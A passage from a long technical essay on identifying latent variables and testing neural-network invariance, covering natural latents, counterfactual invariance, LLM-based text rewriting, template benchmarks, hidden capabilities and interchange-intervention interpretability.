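The theorem recovers the content as a block, without separating the variables inside it. If each pair of images shows the same cow against two different backgrounds, the representation may mix the cow's shape with its coat colour. A researcher could test whether a classifier responds to the cow at all, but not whether it is invariant to coat colour.

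Yao, Rancati and colleagues, in *Unifying Causal Representation Learning with the Invariance Principle*, show that many such theorems have the same structure. The theorems assume that the researcher knows which groups of observations share some property of their latent variables. In a pair of altered images, the shared property is the value of the content. If someone intervenes on the heights of the rectangles, the shared property is the distribution of widths, which stays the same even though no two pictures need show the same rectangle. An encoder recovers the variables that have the shared property, as a block, if it preserves that property and loses no information about those variables. The property must also be specific enough that it would fail if any other variable were mixed in.

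Yao and colleagues count 30 earlier results as special cases. They also derive a new one, in which a single imperfect intervention on each latent variable is enough. (An imperfect intervention changes how a variable depends on its causes without removing the dependence.)

Variables outside the shared blocks are not identifiable in general, unless the encoder keeps all the information in the image and these variables are independent of the shared ones. The cow and camel photographs don't meet the second condition, because the ground is correlated with the animal. Suitable pairs of such photographs could let us recover the animal without recovering the ground.

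The shared property doesn't have to come from a real intervention. Yao and colleagues simulated a chain in which z₁ affects z₂, which affects z₃. They then replaced z₂ with an unrelated variable but left z₃ depending on the old z₂. They call this a "nintervention" because it makes no causal sense for z₂ to change without affecting z₃. They conclude that existing methods designed for interventional data require only that certain distributions stay the same. Finding out which latent variables cause which is a separate problem that requires further assumptions.

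They also applied the principle to videos of ants, in which researchers wanted to know whether exposure to a chemical changed how often the ants groomed one another. A network classified each frame as grooming or not. If R_k is its average loss on experiment k, training minimised

λ Var(R₁, …, R_K) + Σ R_k.

The first term pushes the loss to be equal across experiments, and the second pushes it to be low. When most experiments had no human labels, the error in the estimated effect of the chemical was about as large as the effect with λ = 0, but fell to 20% of the effect on average with λ = 100. Much larger values of λ made the classifier less accurate because they gave too little weight to the second term. These results are good evidence that the principle is useful, but they don't show that the network recovered any particular latent variables, since nobody had a list of the true ones for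 comparison.

For the rectangles, the choice of training pairs determines which variable a method recovers. Two photographs of one rectangle taken from different distances show the same proportions at different apparent sizes. Two pieces cut from the same strip of card have the same width but differ in height. An encoder trained on the first kind of pair would recover u₂, one trained on the second would recover z₂, and both would be correct.

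### Simplicity as extra information

Two descriptions that fit the data equally well are still different functions, and one may be much simpler. The preference for simple functions in the theorem of Zhang and colleagues can therefore favour one list of latent variables over another, even though both fit the images equally well.

The theorem also requires a large collection of tasks, which play much the same role as the pairs. For a network that has to answer many questions about widths and heights and few about areas, z₁ and z₂ will be the more efficient list. With a different collection of tasks, u₁ and u₂ could be more efficient.

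Zhang and colleagues represent every variable by bits because, they argue, computers do so anyway. This loses no information, but their measure of complexity depends on the code. Suppose that two bits, each written as +1 or −1, store a whole number from 0 to 3. In a Gray code, where neighbouring numbers differ by one bit, the second bit is the product of the two ordinary ones. A function that returns the second ordinary bit has degree 1 in the ordinary code and degree 2 in the Gray code. A preference for low degree therefore picks out a list of variables only once the code is fixed. Real networks receive their inputs in a fixed code, so the preference may still be definite in practice, but it depends partly on the network and not only on the world.

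The table summarises what each kind of extra information can recover.

| What the researcher has or assumes | What is identifiable | What remains open |
|---|---|---|
| A linear process and independent variables that aren't normal | Each variable | Order, sign and scale |
| Variables that depend on their own past | Each variable | Order, direction and scale, which may be nonlinear |
| Known segments in which the distributions differ | A function of each variable | Order, and sometimes the variable's sign |
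| Groups of observations that share a property | Each shared block | Everything inside a block, and usually the variables outside it |
| Many tasks and a preference for low degree | Each binary variable | Order and sign |

### Natural latents

All these theorems assume a true list of latent variables exists and concern how to recover it. The theory of natural latents, developed by AI alignment researchers, instead concerns when two observers with different lists can be sure they understand each other. Humans and AI systems might describe the same world with different internal concepts, so someone who wants to give an AI system instructions about the world needs to know whether the human concepts have counterparts in the system.

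Alice and Bob each have a probabilistic model of the same observations, which they both divide into the same two parts, X₁ and X₂. The models make identical predictions but may use different latent variables, Λ_A and Λ_B. Each latent variable explains all the dependence between the two parts, so X₁ and X₂ are independent given Λ_A, and also given Λ_B. This condition is called mediation in the theory.

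Alice can be certain that her latent variable, Λ_A, is a function of whichever one Bob uses if and only if Λ_A also satisfies a condition called redundancy. Redundancy means that X₁ and X₂ each determine Λ_A on their own. A latent variable that satisfies both conditions is called natural.

To see why redundancy is enough, we can write Λ_A as both f₁(X₁) and f₂(X₂). Once we fix Λ_B, X₁ and X₂ are independent, so f₁(X₁) and f₂(X₂) are independent too. But they are also always equal, and two independent quantities that are always equal must be constant. Fixing Λ_B therefore fixes Λ_A.

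Redundancy is also necessary, because Bob could choose an uninteresting latent variable such as X₁ itself, since X₁ and X₂ are trivially independent given X₁. Alice's latent variable then has to be a function of X₁. Bob could also choose X₂, so Alice's has to be a function of X₂ as well.

The temperature of a gas in equilibrium comes close to meeting both conditions. A measurement of any reasonably large region gives the temperature of the whole, and once we know the temperature, the detailed states of distant regions are nearly independent. The theorem has an approximate version for such cases, with errors measured in bits. For example, if someone tosses a coin of unknown bias in two batches of 1,000, the same side nearly always has the majority in both, and knowing the results of one batch leaves only about 0.06 bits of uncertainty about the majority in the other. The theorem then guarantees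 that the coin's bias nearly determines the majority.

Many distributions have no natural latent. An exact one exists only if X₁ and X₂ are independent given some quantity that can be computed from either of them alone. Readings from two thermometers with separate normally distributed errors don't meet this condition, because no quantity except a constant can be computed exactly from each reading on its own.

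Even where a natural latent exists, it doesn't settle the dispute about the rectangles. Suppose we cut each picture of a centred rectangle down the middle. Each half shows the full height and half the width, so each half determines both z₁ and z₂. If nothing else varies, the pair (z₁, z₂) satisfies both conditions. But the pair (u₁, u₂) does too, since each pair determines the other. The theorem guarantees that natural latents are unique only up to an invertible function. The two researchers can therefore translate between their descriptions, but I(θ) depends on the individual variables.

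If the two observations are instead pieces cut from one strip of card, the natural latent is their width. As with the paired images, the variable the theorem identifies depends on how someone divides the observations.

### Whether some latent variables are privileged

The theory often comes with a stronger claim that the world generally has natural latents and that sufficiently capable learners will converge on them. The evidence for convergence is fairly broad. Children learn words from a handful of examples, so they must already share most of the relevant categories with adults. Neural networks contain many features that people can interpret, and researchers can sometimes join parts of separately trained networks into a working network.

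One critic accepts the mathematics and the evidence but offers a different explanation for why networks converge on similar variables. Most of these networks learned from photographs and text that people made about things that interest them, and cameras record the wavelengths that human eyes can see. The networks also have similar inductive biases, such as a preference for simple functions. On this view, the networks converge because their data and biases are alike, and networks trained only on protein folding or quantum simulations might learn very different variables. The critic also suspects a selection effect, since researchers tend to report the features they recognise. The clearest examples of shared features are detectors for edges and curves, which are close to a mathematically optimal way of encoding images, and the evidence for features such as "dog" is weaker.

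A defender could answer that convergence should appear as training data become more varied, and that a system trained on photographs, medical scans and protein structures together would have to learn what these have in common. The critic replies that people chose and built all the instruments that produce such data, and that physical theories at different scales don't always fit together smoothly enough to suggest a single underlying description.

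The identifiability theorems fit the critic's explanation well, because they show that a list of latent variables becomes determinate only when something is added to the images. If two networks receive the same additions, they should arrive at similar lists whether or not the world favours those lists. But the results of Locatello and colleagues suggest that even shared data and biases may not be enough to ensure this. Their models had the same architecture, objective and data, but differed greatly in how well their coordinates matched the known latent variables. Networks can have similar representations and still use different coordinates, because a rotation preserves the distances between representations of different images. Two networks would therefore count as identical in a comparison based on distances even if one used z₁ and z₂ and the other used u₁ and u₂.

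For a classifier of cows and camels, it hardly matters which explanation is right. An engineer who wants to know whether the classifier relies on the background only needs people and the network to divide up such photographs in similar ways. Training on photographs that people took makes this likely. Which explanation is right matters more for systems trained on data that people don't understand well.

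Another critic objects to calling a model's latent variables causes at all. A variational autoencoder can fit its data very well without its latent variables meaning anything, and its mathematics doesn't require them to be causes. A picture of a handwritten digit exists because someone thought of a number, moved a pen and scanned the paper. Digit classifiers compute a summary of the picture instead of reconstructing these events. The summary can't have caused the picture because it describes the same moment as the picture. The critic would allow only that an earlier summary is, loosely speaking, a cause of a later one.

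In reply to this argument, a statistician gave the example of a camera filming a moving object. Let z be the object's position, orientation and velocity, and x the pixels. The present z is enough to predict the future z, but one frame of pixels isn't enough to predict later frames, because it doesn't show the velocity. It therefore seems useful to regard z as a cause of x. The critic answered that the physical object caused the pixels and that z is only a description of some aspects of the object.

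Both views seem right, because they are about different things. The ground under a cow affects the photograph, and someone could change it by spreading sand. The number that a network computes to represent the ground does not cause the photograph, and its good fit to the data is no evidence that changing it corresponds to anything one could do in a field. The invariance account is about variables like the ground itself. The critic's argument is a good reason not to obtain the account's list of latent variables simply by training a generative model and reading off its coordinates.

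The same distinction suggests that some latent variables are privileged in the modest sense that they correspond to separate parts of the process that produces the data. If a workshop's cutting machine has one dial for height and another for width, z₁ and z₂ correspond to separate parts of the process. If the workshop instead enlarges or shrinks templates of various proportions, u₁ and u₂ correspond to separate parts. One can discover which is the case by turning the dials, but not by looking at finished rectangles.

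A statement about invariance should therefore specify the intervention, not just the variable. The network that reports width is invariant to a change in height if the width is held fixed, but not if the proportions are held fixed, because the width then changes too.

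## Testing invariance when the generating process is unknown

Researchers can't run or invert G for a photograph found online or a customer's review, so they can't intervene on its causes directly. They can instead look in ordinary data for statistical patterns that an invariant network would have to produce, or edit finished photographs and sentences.

### What invariance implies about ordinary data

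Veitch, D'Amour and colleagues (2021), in *Counterfactual Invariance to Spurious Correlations*, call a predictor f counterfactually invariant to an attribute Z if

f(X(z)) = f(X(z′))

for all values z and z′, apart from cases with probability zero. X(z) is the input that would have existed if Z had been z. One of their examples is a program that judges the sentiment of a sentence and changes its answer when the gender of the sentence's subject changes.

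The data never contain both versions of an input. A customer who writes "He was rude about the refund" doesn't write a second review of the same visit with a saleswoman in it. But the definition still has consequences for the reviews that do exist, because an invariant predictor can use only the part of the text that gender doesn't affect, such as the words "rude about the refund". Whether that part is correlated with gender depends on how the label arose.

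Suppose the label Y is the customer's rating, which comes first and causally affects the text of the review. Gender and rating may be correlated in the data, but the gender-free part of the text is connected to gender only through the rating. Among reviews with the same rating, that part is therefore independent of gender, and so are the predictions of an invariant predictor.

Now suppose the label records whether other readers found the review helpful, so the text affects the label. Gender and helpfulness might be correlated because one website has generous readers and mostly female sales staff. The gender-free part of the text and the choice of website both affect the label, but neither affects the other. An invariant predictor's output is therefore independent of gender across all reviews. It need not be independent among reviews with the same label, because a review that strict readers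 found helpful probably has better text than one that generous readers did.

The correlation can also come from selection, for instance if an editor kept mainly the helpful reviews about women and the unhelpful ones about men. The table gives the condition for each case, where ⊥ means "is independent of".

| Causal direction | Source of the correlation between Y and Z | Condition on an invariant predictor |
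|---|---|---|
| Label affects text | Common cause or selection | f(X) ⊥ Z given Y |
| Text affects label | Common cause, no selection | f(X) ⊥ Z |
| Text affects label | Selection, no common cause | f(X) ⊥ Z given Y, if the parts of the text that Z affects are irrelevant to the label |

Testing for the wrong invariance condition can penalise a perfect predictor. If good and bad ratings are equally common, and 80% of good reviews but 20% of bad ones are about women, a program that gets every rating right will label 80% of the reviews about women good and 20% of those about men. Its output depends on gender overall, but not among reviews with the same rating.

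Veitch and colleagues turned these conditions into training penalties. The marginal penalty measures the distance between the distributions of outputs when Z = 0 and when Z = 1. The conditional penalty measures this distance separately for each label. The researchers fine-tuned BERT on Amazon reviews in which they had respelled common words such as "the" according to an artificial binary attribute. They could then produce true counterfactuals by switching the spelling. Because ratings affect the text of a review, the conditional penalty was the right one. It made predicted labels change less often after the switch. A strong marginal penalty did too, but it made the predictions less accurate.

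They also used MNLI, a dataset of sentence pairs in which words such as "not" are correlated with the label "contradiction". The people who wrote the sentences were given the label first, so the conditional penalty was again the right one. It improved accuracy on the group of examples where the model did worst, and the marginal penalty did not. This supports the theory, but it is weaker evidence of invariance than the result on the respelled reviews, because higher accuracy on rare combinations of words and labels doesn't show that individual predictions stay the same.

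### Passing the test without being invariant

An invariant predictor has to satisfy the condition for its causal structure, so a clear violation shows that it isn't invariant. But a predictor can satisfy the condition without being invariant. Suppose half the sentences about men and half the sentences about women are in the past tense, and the rest are in the present tense. A program answers "positive" for past-tense sentences about women and present-tense sentences about men, and "negative" for the rest. It gives each answer half the time for both genders, so its output is independent of gender. But changing the gender in any sentence while keeping the tense the same reverses the answer.

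*Results on Counterfactual Invariance* (Fawkes and Evans, 2023) gives an abstract version of this example and proves that no set of such independence conditions puts a lower limit on how often predictions agree across counterfactuals. In its binary case, if p is the probability of a negative answer for both genders, the share of answers that would stay the same if the gender were changed can be anything from |1 − 2p| to 1. With p = ½, that range is 0 to 1. With p = 0.1, the share must be at least 0.8, but only because the program answers "positive" 90% of the time for both genders.

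As with average loss, the comparison is between distributions, so individual changes can cancel out.

For discrete variables, Fawkes and Evans also prove that in almost all causal models, an invariant predictor can use only variables that Z doesn't affect. If Z affects every variable, only constant predictors are invariant. The invariance account can still hold, because "almost all" is used in a technical sense that allows exceptions, and the invertible processes of Lubana and colleagues are among them. In these processes, the background affects the photograph as a whole, but a network can still work out the animal from the photograph and ignore the rest. In a typical model covered by the theorem, changing the background would sometimes change the animal too, and then no such calculation would work. The theorem is a good reason not to assume that a useful invariant predictor exists, especially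 when an attribute such as gender may have affected nearly everything recorded about a person.

### Editing the input

We can edit an input and compare the network's answers to the two versions. The simplest method is to edit by hand, for example by changing "He was rude about the refund" to "She was rude about the refund". A person can check that nothing else has changed. Changing only the gender is harder when the sentence contains a name. Replacing "Peter" with "Chloe" changes the subject's gender but also suggests a younger person. If the network's answer changes, it may be responding to age. If the effects of age and gender are equal and opposite, the answer will stay the same and the network will look invariant to gender when it isn't.

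Edits can also leave traces. Someone who cuts a cow out of a meadow and pastes it onto sand may leave a thin outline of grass around it, and a network that responds to the outline will look sensitive to the background. Training on edited images creates the opposite risk, that a network will learn to recognise pasted images and ignore the background only in those. It would then pass a test made with the same editing tool but fail on real photographs. Xiao and colleagues partly controlled for traces by comparing two sets of images that both had pasted backgrounds.

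A test can also go wrong by using an input that the process could not have produced, as opposed to one that is merely missing from the data. Someone could photograph a cow on sand even if the data contains no such image, but no combination of animal and ground produces a cow on sand with a grassy outline. A network may answer erratically when it receives such an image, which looks like sensitivity, or give the same default answer to every strange image, which looks like invariance. In text, changing only the pronoun in "He shaved off his beard before the wedding" produces a possible but very unusual sentence, and the answer could change because the sentence is odd.

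Editing a finished input, even cleanly, can give a different result from changing its cause. Mouli and Ribeiro (2021), in *Neural Networks for Learning Counterfactual G-Invariances from Single Environments*, prove this for transformations such as flips and rotations. For example, suppose a process flips a picture upside down and then turns it 90 degrees clockwise. Without the flip, the result would have been the original picture turned clockwise. But flipping the finished picture gives the original turned anticlockwise. A network can therefore be invariant to flipping finished pictures and still change its answer when the earlier flip is left out. This matters if the label depends on the direction of the turn.

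Mouli and Ribeiro also show that for the two tests to agree, the irrelevant transformations have to form a normal subgroup of all the transformations. This condition holds if rotations are irrelevant and flips matter, but not the other way round.

### When a language model does the editing

Editing thousands of texts by hand is slow, so researchers often use a language model. *Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics* (2025) contains a typical prompt, which instructs the model to improve one attribute of a response, preserve everything else, and then check that it has done so. A model can follow such instructions imperfectly and still report success.

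*RATE* (Reber, Richardson and colleagues, 2024) studied this problem in reward models, which are networks that score a language model's responses as a stand-in for human preferences. GPT-4o nearly always corrected typing errors when asked to change another attribute, so the measured effect of that attribute also included the effect of the corrections.

They solve this by rewriting each text twice. The second rewrite restores the attribute's original value, and the experimenter compares the two rewrites with each other instead of comparing the first with the original. In an invented example, network A gives an extra point for text without typing errors and ignores gender, while network B gives the same extra point but subtracts one when the subject is a woman.

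| Version | Subject | Typing errors | Network A | Network B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | Man | Yes | 5 | 5 |
| Rewrite | Woman | No | 6 | 5 |
| Rewrite of the rewrite | Man | No | 6 | 6 |

Comparing the first two rows wrongly suggests that network A is sensitive to gender and network B is invariant to it. Comparing the last two rows gives the correct result for both.

The original and the second rewrite have the same value of the attribute, so any difference between their scores comes from the editing. Reber and colleagues tested a reward model called ArmoRM on texts whose sentiment had been reversed and then restored. The distribution of scores for the restored texts differed from the distribution for the originals.

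Reber and colleagues' method gives an unbiased estimate of the average effect under two assumptions. The unintended changes must not depend on the direction of the rewrite, and their effect on the score must add to the other effects without interacting with them. The first assumption fails if the language model uses warmer language whenever it rewrites a man as a woman. The second fails if the network lowers the score more for typing errors in texts about women. They present these assumptions as sufficient conditions, to show that imperfect rewrites can work.

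The method also estimates only an average effect, which can be zero even when individual scores change. An experimenter testing for invariance should also look at the spread of the differences, although some of it will come from random variation in the rewrites.

### Problems generated from templates

Arithmetic problems avoid many of these faults because the experimenter can write the process that generates them. In the template "[Name] picks x [fruit] on Monday and y on Tuesday. How many is that in total?", the latent variables are the name, the kind of fruit and the two numbers. The answer should stay the same when the name changes and change to a known new value when a number does, so one set of problems can test both invariance and sensitivity.

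In 2024, Iman Mirzadeh and colleagues at Apple turned 100 school arithmetic problems into templates of this kind and generated 50 versions of each. Models generally scored lower when the numbers changed. The researchers also added statements that sounded relevant but did not affect the answer, for example that five of the kiwis someone had picked were smaller than average. Some models subtracted the five. These statements lowered the models' accuracy by up to 65%.

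In 2025, Kaixuan Huang and colleagues studied changes that should alter the solution. They took 279 of the hardest problems in a standard mathematics benchmark and made two altered versions of each. The original method still solved one version, while the other looked similar but needed a different method. Accuracy on the version needing a new method fell by about 16 points for o1-mini and 13 for a Gemini 2.0 model. Some errors came from applying the original method where it no longer worked, which a test that changed only irrelevant details would not have revealed.

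Those models are now well out of date, so the figures are better evidence that such tests are useful than of how current systems behave. The tests with irrelevant statements also have a weakness, because people who write arithmetic problems rarely mention facts that don't matter, and a reader therefore has some reason to assume that the size of the kiwis is relevant. Subtracting five may be a reasonable guess about what the writer intended, though the answer is still wrong.

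### Finding invariances without naming them first

All these tests start from an attribute that someone has thought of. Rombach, Esser and Ommer (2020), in *Making Sense of CNNs*, instead start from a network's representation h(x) and generate other images that have the same representation. The representation has discarded whatever varies among those images.

The method has three steps.

1. Train an encoder E that compresses an image into a code, and a decoder D that reconstructs the image from it. The code E(x) contains the information in h(x) as well as what h(x) leaves out.
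2. Train an invertible network t to separate the two, so that v = t(E(x) | h(x)) contains only what h(x) leaves out and follows a standard normal distribution.
3. Keep h(x), draw a new v at random, run t backwards and decode the result. The new image is D(t⁻¹(v | h(x))).

Rombach and colleagues applied this to FaceNet, a face-recognition network, generating 250 images for each of 100 photographs at several layers. The images varied more at deeper layers. The direction the person faced varied most at the deepest layer, which is desirable in a network meant to recognise people from any angle, but glasses were preserved at every layer. When the researchers edited photographs to change one attribute at a time, changes to glasses and gender moved FaceNet's representation especially far. The researchers suggest that the network may fail to recognise people who have put on glasses.

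They also compared two versions of ResNet-50, an image classifier. Images generated from the standard version's representation of small patches of an animal's texture convincingly showed the whole animal. When they removed the texture from a photograph but kept the shapes, the generated images were no longer recognisable. The second version, trained on images with altered textures, preserved the shapes instead. They could see this difference without deciding in advance to compare shape and texture, though a test of one against the other could also have found it.

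Naming what varies still requires outside information, because images alone don't determine a list of latent variables. Rombach and colleagues therefore train another invertible network on pairs of images that share an attribute, such as two people who are both smiling.

A more serious limitation is that the method generates only images that are likely under the training distribution. This restriction is deliberate and is meant to exclude unnatural images, such as adversarial ones. But suppose h(x) contains only the background, and all the training photographs show cows on grass or camels on sand. Given a representation of grass, the method will generate grass with a cow on it every time. The animal's shape will seem to be preserved, although the representation contains no information about it. The method can reveal unexpected invariances within the data, but it can't separate attributes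 that always occur together.

### How hard the general problem is

Ensign, Neville and colleagues (2017), in *The Complexity of Explaining Neural Networks Through (group) Invariants*, ask whether an efficient algorithm could find a network's invariances in general. They consider groups of transformations, such as all reorderings of the inputs, and prove that various questions about these invariances are NP-hard, even when an approximate answer is good enough. The result applies to any kind of network that is universal, meaning roughly that it can represent any function of the relevant type.

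An algorithm that quickly answered an NP-hard question for every network could also be used to solve thousands of well-known problems that have no known fast method. Most computer scientists believe no such algorithm exists, but this is unproven. Ensign and colleagues say the key idea is that anyone who can find a problem's symmetries can solve it.

A simple construction, which is not theirs, shows how this can happen. Let φ be a logical formula with n true-or-false variables a₁, …, aₙ, and build a network that outputs 1 if φ(a) is true and an extra input b is 1, and 0 otherwise. Changing b changes the output only when φ(a) is true, so the network is invariant to b if and only if no values of a₁, …, aₙ make φ true. Deciding whether a formula can be made true is the standard example of an NP-hard problem, so checking even one named invariance is hard in the worst case. With 30 variables, b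 might affect the output in just one of about 1.07 billion combinations.

*Reasoning Shortcuts and Value Symmetries* (2026) proves a related result for sets of logical constraints written as compact circuits. Deciding whether the symmetries of the constraints leave a given variable unchanged is coNP-complete, as is deciding whether a formula has no solution. The paper does not study trained networks.

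These results concern the hardest cases and exact or guaranteed answers. The networks people actually train may not be hard to analyse, and an experimenter may still be able to detect a strong dependence by sampling. If changing b altered the output for 1% of inputs, 300 random trials would have about a 95% chance of finding at least one such input. Sampling is likely to miss rare dependences, such as a backdoor with an unusual trigger.

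*Neural Discovery of Permutation Subgroups* (2023) describes a way to learn an unknown symmetry from data when the symmetry belongs to a known family, such as reorderings of some k of the n inputs. The method trains a linear transformation together with a network that already has a larger symmetry. Experiments on sums of digits in images and on symmetric polynomials support the method. The researcher has to choose the family beforehand, and the method won't find a symmetry outside it.

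## Whether looking inside the network identifies its mechanism

A test on edited inputs covers only the changes someone thought to make. An experimenter with a network's parameters can also record and change the values it computes between input and output. Researchers disagree about how much this adds. According to one theorem, behaviour alone reveals a complete causal model if the tests are broad enough. But experiments have found abilities inside networks that ordinary prompts did not bring out, and two networks can give the same output for every input while computing it differently.

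### How much behaviour can reveal

Richens and Everitt (2024), in *Robust agents learn causal world models*, consider an agent that observes part of its environment and then chooses an action, for which it receives a score. Before the agent observes anything, someone may intervene on any of the environment's variables, and the agent knows which intervention took place. Richens and Everitt prove that if the agent always chooses the best action, an observer can work out from its choices how all the variables that affect the score, including those the agent never sees, cause one another, and with what probabilities.

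The interventions are "local", meaning that each one replaces a variable's value v with f(v), regardless of the other variables' values. For example, spreading sand under every animal is a local intervention. The agent must also handle mixtures, in which the experimenter makes one intervention with probability q and another with probability 1 − q.

The proof depends on these mixtures. Suppose an agent has to guess whether an animal is a cow or a camel without seeing the photograph (hiding an input counts as an intervention), and scores a point for each correct guess. We want to find p, the probability that the animal is a camel after a crew has spread sand. With probability q we replace the animal with a cow, and otherwise we spread sand and leave the animal alone. The probability of a camel is then (1 − q)p. A perfect agent answers "camel" while this is above ½ and "cow" once it is below.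 If it switches at q*, then

p = 1 / (2(1 − q*)).

If the agent switches at q* = 0.375, we can therefore infer that p = 0.8. If p is below ½, the agent answers "cow" from the start, and we mix in camels instead. Repeating the procedure with grass shows whether the ground affects which animal appears. The general proof works by finding such switching points for the whole environment and calculating the causal model from them.

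The theorem assumes that the agent's action doesn't influence the variables that determine its score. This is true of classification but not of a robot moving around a room, although Richens and Everitt expect that they could extend the result. The theorem also requires that the best action depends on how the environment behaves and that the observer knows how the scoring works. It doesn't cover a few finely balanced environments, such as one where a variable changes only the spread of a second variable and the score depends only on the second variable's average.

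Real agents make mistakes, so a second theorem allows the agent's average score to fall short of the best possible by up to δ. The observer can then recover an approximate model, which may miss weak causal links and whose errors grow in proportion to δ when δ is small. Conversely, by a third theorem, an agent with a good causal model can choose good actions under these interventions. The same model would also work for any other way of scoring outcomes in that environment.

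These theorems also imply that if the data don't determine whether one variable causes another, no training procedure can reliably produce an agent that adapts to every intervention, because we could infer the causal relationship from the agent's choices.

The theorem is less informative about how a network works. Richens and Everitt say that the agent "has learned" a causal model in the sense that its choices contain the same information as the model. A table listing the best action for every intervention would satisfy this too. The theorem's condition is also far stricter than anything we usually ask of a classifier. The shape-based classifier works on any ground, but if we hid the photograph and announced that nine in ten animals were now camels, it couldn't use that information. So the theorem doesn't imply that it has a causal model of cows, camels and scenery. Richens and Everitt expect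 that an agent that adapts to fewer interventions will still reveal part of the causal model.

### Abilities that ordinary prompts miss

Behavioural tests can also miss something a network can do. In *Emergence of Hidden Capabilities*, Park, Okawa and colleagues (2024) trained diffusion models, which turn random noise into an image that fits a description. The training set had 2,048 images each of large red circles, large blue circles and small red circles. They then asked the models for small blue circles, which the models had never seen, and used a separate classifier to judge the colour and size of the results.

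The researchers trained five models. Given ordinary descriptions, some produced small blue circles almost every time after about 8,000 training steps, while others never learned to. The researchers then added the component for "blue" to the internal activations of copies saved earlier in training. With this intervention, all five models produced small blue circles from about step 6,000. The intervention didn't work on copies from before that point, so it probably didn't supply the ability itself.

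Park and colleagues think the later training mostly taught the models to connect descriptions with an ability they already had. As evidence, they put the part of a fully trained model that processes descriptions into earlier copies of the same model. These copies also began to produce the right images at around step 6,000.

The gap was larger for photographs of celebrities' faces. After two million training steps, a model still could not produce images of women wearing hats when prompted, because its training data did not include that combination. With interventions inside the network, its accuracy began to rise after about 500,000 steps.

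Another result from the circles weakens this case for looking inside the network. Park and colleagues also exaggerated the description, for example by changing the requested RGB colour from (0.4, 0.4, 0.6) to (0.3, 0.3, 0.7). This worked as early in training as the internal intervention did, so a tester who had tried a wider range of descriptions would have found the ability without looking inside. For the women in hats, they compared internal interventions only with ordinary descriptions, so exaggeration might have worked there too. The experiments show that testing with a narrow set of prompts can badly underestimate what a network can do, but they are weaker evidence that behavioural testing in general does.

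### Copying a value from one run into another

The better argument for looking inside concerns networks whose behaviour is identical. Suppose a network reads four letters and has to answer "yes" if the first pair and the second pair are alike in whether they match:

answer = "yes" if and only if (x₁ = x₂) = (x₃ = x₄).

In one task, the input is four letters, and the answer is "yes" if the first two letters and the last two letters both match, or if neither pair does. AABB and ABCD both get "yes", while AABC gets "no". One algorithm for this task works out L, whether the first two letters match, and R, whether the last two match, and then compares L with R. Another keeps the first letter as it is and works out the answer from all four letters in a single step. Since the two algorithms agree on every input, they have the same response function and the same invariances, and no behavioural test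 can separate them.

An interchange intervention can identify a network's mechanism because it copies an internal value from a run on one input into a run on another. If that value plays the role of a variable in the proposed algorithm, the network's answer should change as the algorithm predicts.

The first input is AABC, where L is true and R is false, so the answer is "no". The second is ABCC, where L is false and R is true, so the answer is also "no". We run the network on AABC but overwrite one internal value with the value it had in the run on ABCC.

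| What the copied value might hold | In the run on AABC | Copied from ABCC | Predicted answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whether the first two letters match | true | false | yes |
| The first letter | A | A | no |

In the first row, L becomes false and R is still false, so the two are now equal. If the network answers "yes", the result fits the first algorithm and counts against the second, at least as a description of that value. One swap could give a matching answer by chance, so experimenters try many pairs of inputs. The interchange intervention accuracy is the share of swaps in which the network's answer matches the algorithm's. If the answers match for every relevant intervention, the algorithm is a causal abstraction of the network.

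These swaps give true counterfactuals, unlike edited photographs, because a network is a known function. We can run it again with one value changed and get exactly what it would have computed with that value.

Networks often spread a variable over many neurons, so there may be no single value to copy. Researchers therefore use an invertible function φ, called an alignment map, to rewrite the activations h(x) in new coordinates. They swap some coordinates between the two runs and then apply φ⁻¹ to get activations that the rest of the network can use. Usually φ is a rotation or reflection, which they train to make the network's answers match the algorithm's as often as possible.

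### Thousands of explanations for one small network

A perfect score would be more convincing if only one algorithm, in one part of the network, could achieve it. *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (Méloux, Portet and colleagues, 2025) tested whether this was the case in networks small enough to search almost exhaustively. The first was a network with two hidden layers of three neurons each that computed XOR, which is 1 when exactly one of two binary inputs is 1.

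They tried two common ways of explaining a network. The first is to look for a circuit, a part of the network that still gives the right answers with the rest removed, and then interpret each of its neurons as a logic gate. They found 85 circuits that worked perfectly, with an average of 535.8 consistent interpretations each, or 45,543 in all.

The second way is to start with an algorithm and use interchange interventions to look for its variables in the network. Méloux and colleagues tested just two algorithms for XOR and found 159 different placements of their variables with perfect accuracy, including at least one for each algorithm.

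One neuron can fit several interpretations. If a neuron outputs the sum of two binary inputs, its value is 0, 1 or 2. It acts as an OR gate if both 1 and 2 count as "true", and as an AND gate if only 2 does. Both readings are consistent with every input. The disagreement is rather artificial, because "the neuron holds the sum" covers both readings, but the search allowed only variables with two values, so it excluded that description. The count of 45,543 may therefore exaggerate how much the explanations conflict. The 85 circuits don't depend on how anyone interprets the neurons, though.

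The problem got worse as the networks grew. When Méloux and colleagues increased the hidden layers from two neurons to five, the median number of explanations rose from 38 to 910,000 for the first method and from 8 to 3,700 for the second. These medians exclude networks for which they found no explanation. No network had exactly one interpretation by the first method, and fewer than 2% had exactly one placement by the second.

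Training a network on several logic gates at once reduced the number of explanations, although the effect levelled off after four gates. Méloux and colleagues had expected the reduction, since a network with more tasks has fewer neurons available for each. The result also resembles the theorem of Zhang and colleagues, in which many tasks were needed to identify the latent variables.

They could not search a large network in the same way, but they trained one to tell handwritten 0s from 1s and searched its last few layers, which had three neurons each. Those layers alone contained 3,209 working circuits. If the earlier layers contain any working circuit, the whole network must have at least that many.

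This differs from the difficulty of recovering latent variables from photographs, where the experimenter lacks information about the process. Méloux and colleagues knew every parameter of their networks and could make any intervention they liked. The explanations still weren't unique, because more than one could pass the tests.

### When the map does the computing

Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, asked what happens if φ can be any invertible function. They proved that every algorithm for a task is then a causal abstraction of every network that performs the task, on five assumptions:

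1. The possible inputs can be listed one by one, as strings of text can.
2. Different inputs produce different activations at every layer.
3. At every layer, some activations lead to each possible answer.
4. The network has enough layers and neurons to hold the algorithm's variables in the right order, with at least one neuron to spare in each layer.
5. The network performs the task correctly.

The theorem covers the interventions that researchers normally use, in which every copied value comes from a run on some input.

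In the proof, φ can work like a lookup table. The activations identify the input, by the second assumption, so φ can find the input, calculate the value of the algorithm's variable, and write it in one coordinate, while the spare coordinate stores everything else. After a swap, the coordinates may form a combination that no ordinary input produces. The inverse map can then send this combination to activations that lead to the answer the algorithm predicts, which exist by the third assumption. In the task with four letters, such a map would find L even in a network that had memorised the answers.

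Sutter and colleagues prove that, ignoring rounding, the second assumption almost certainly holds for transformers with random parameters. The third assumption can fail for some networks, although in practice language models seem able to produce all their possible outputs.

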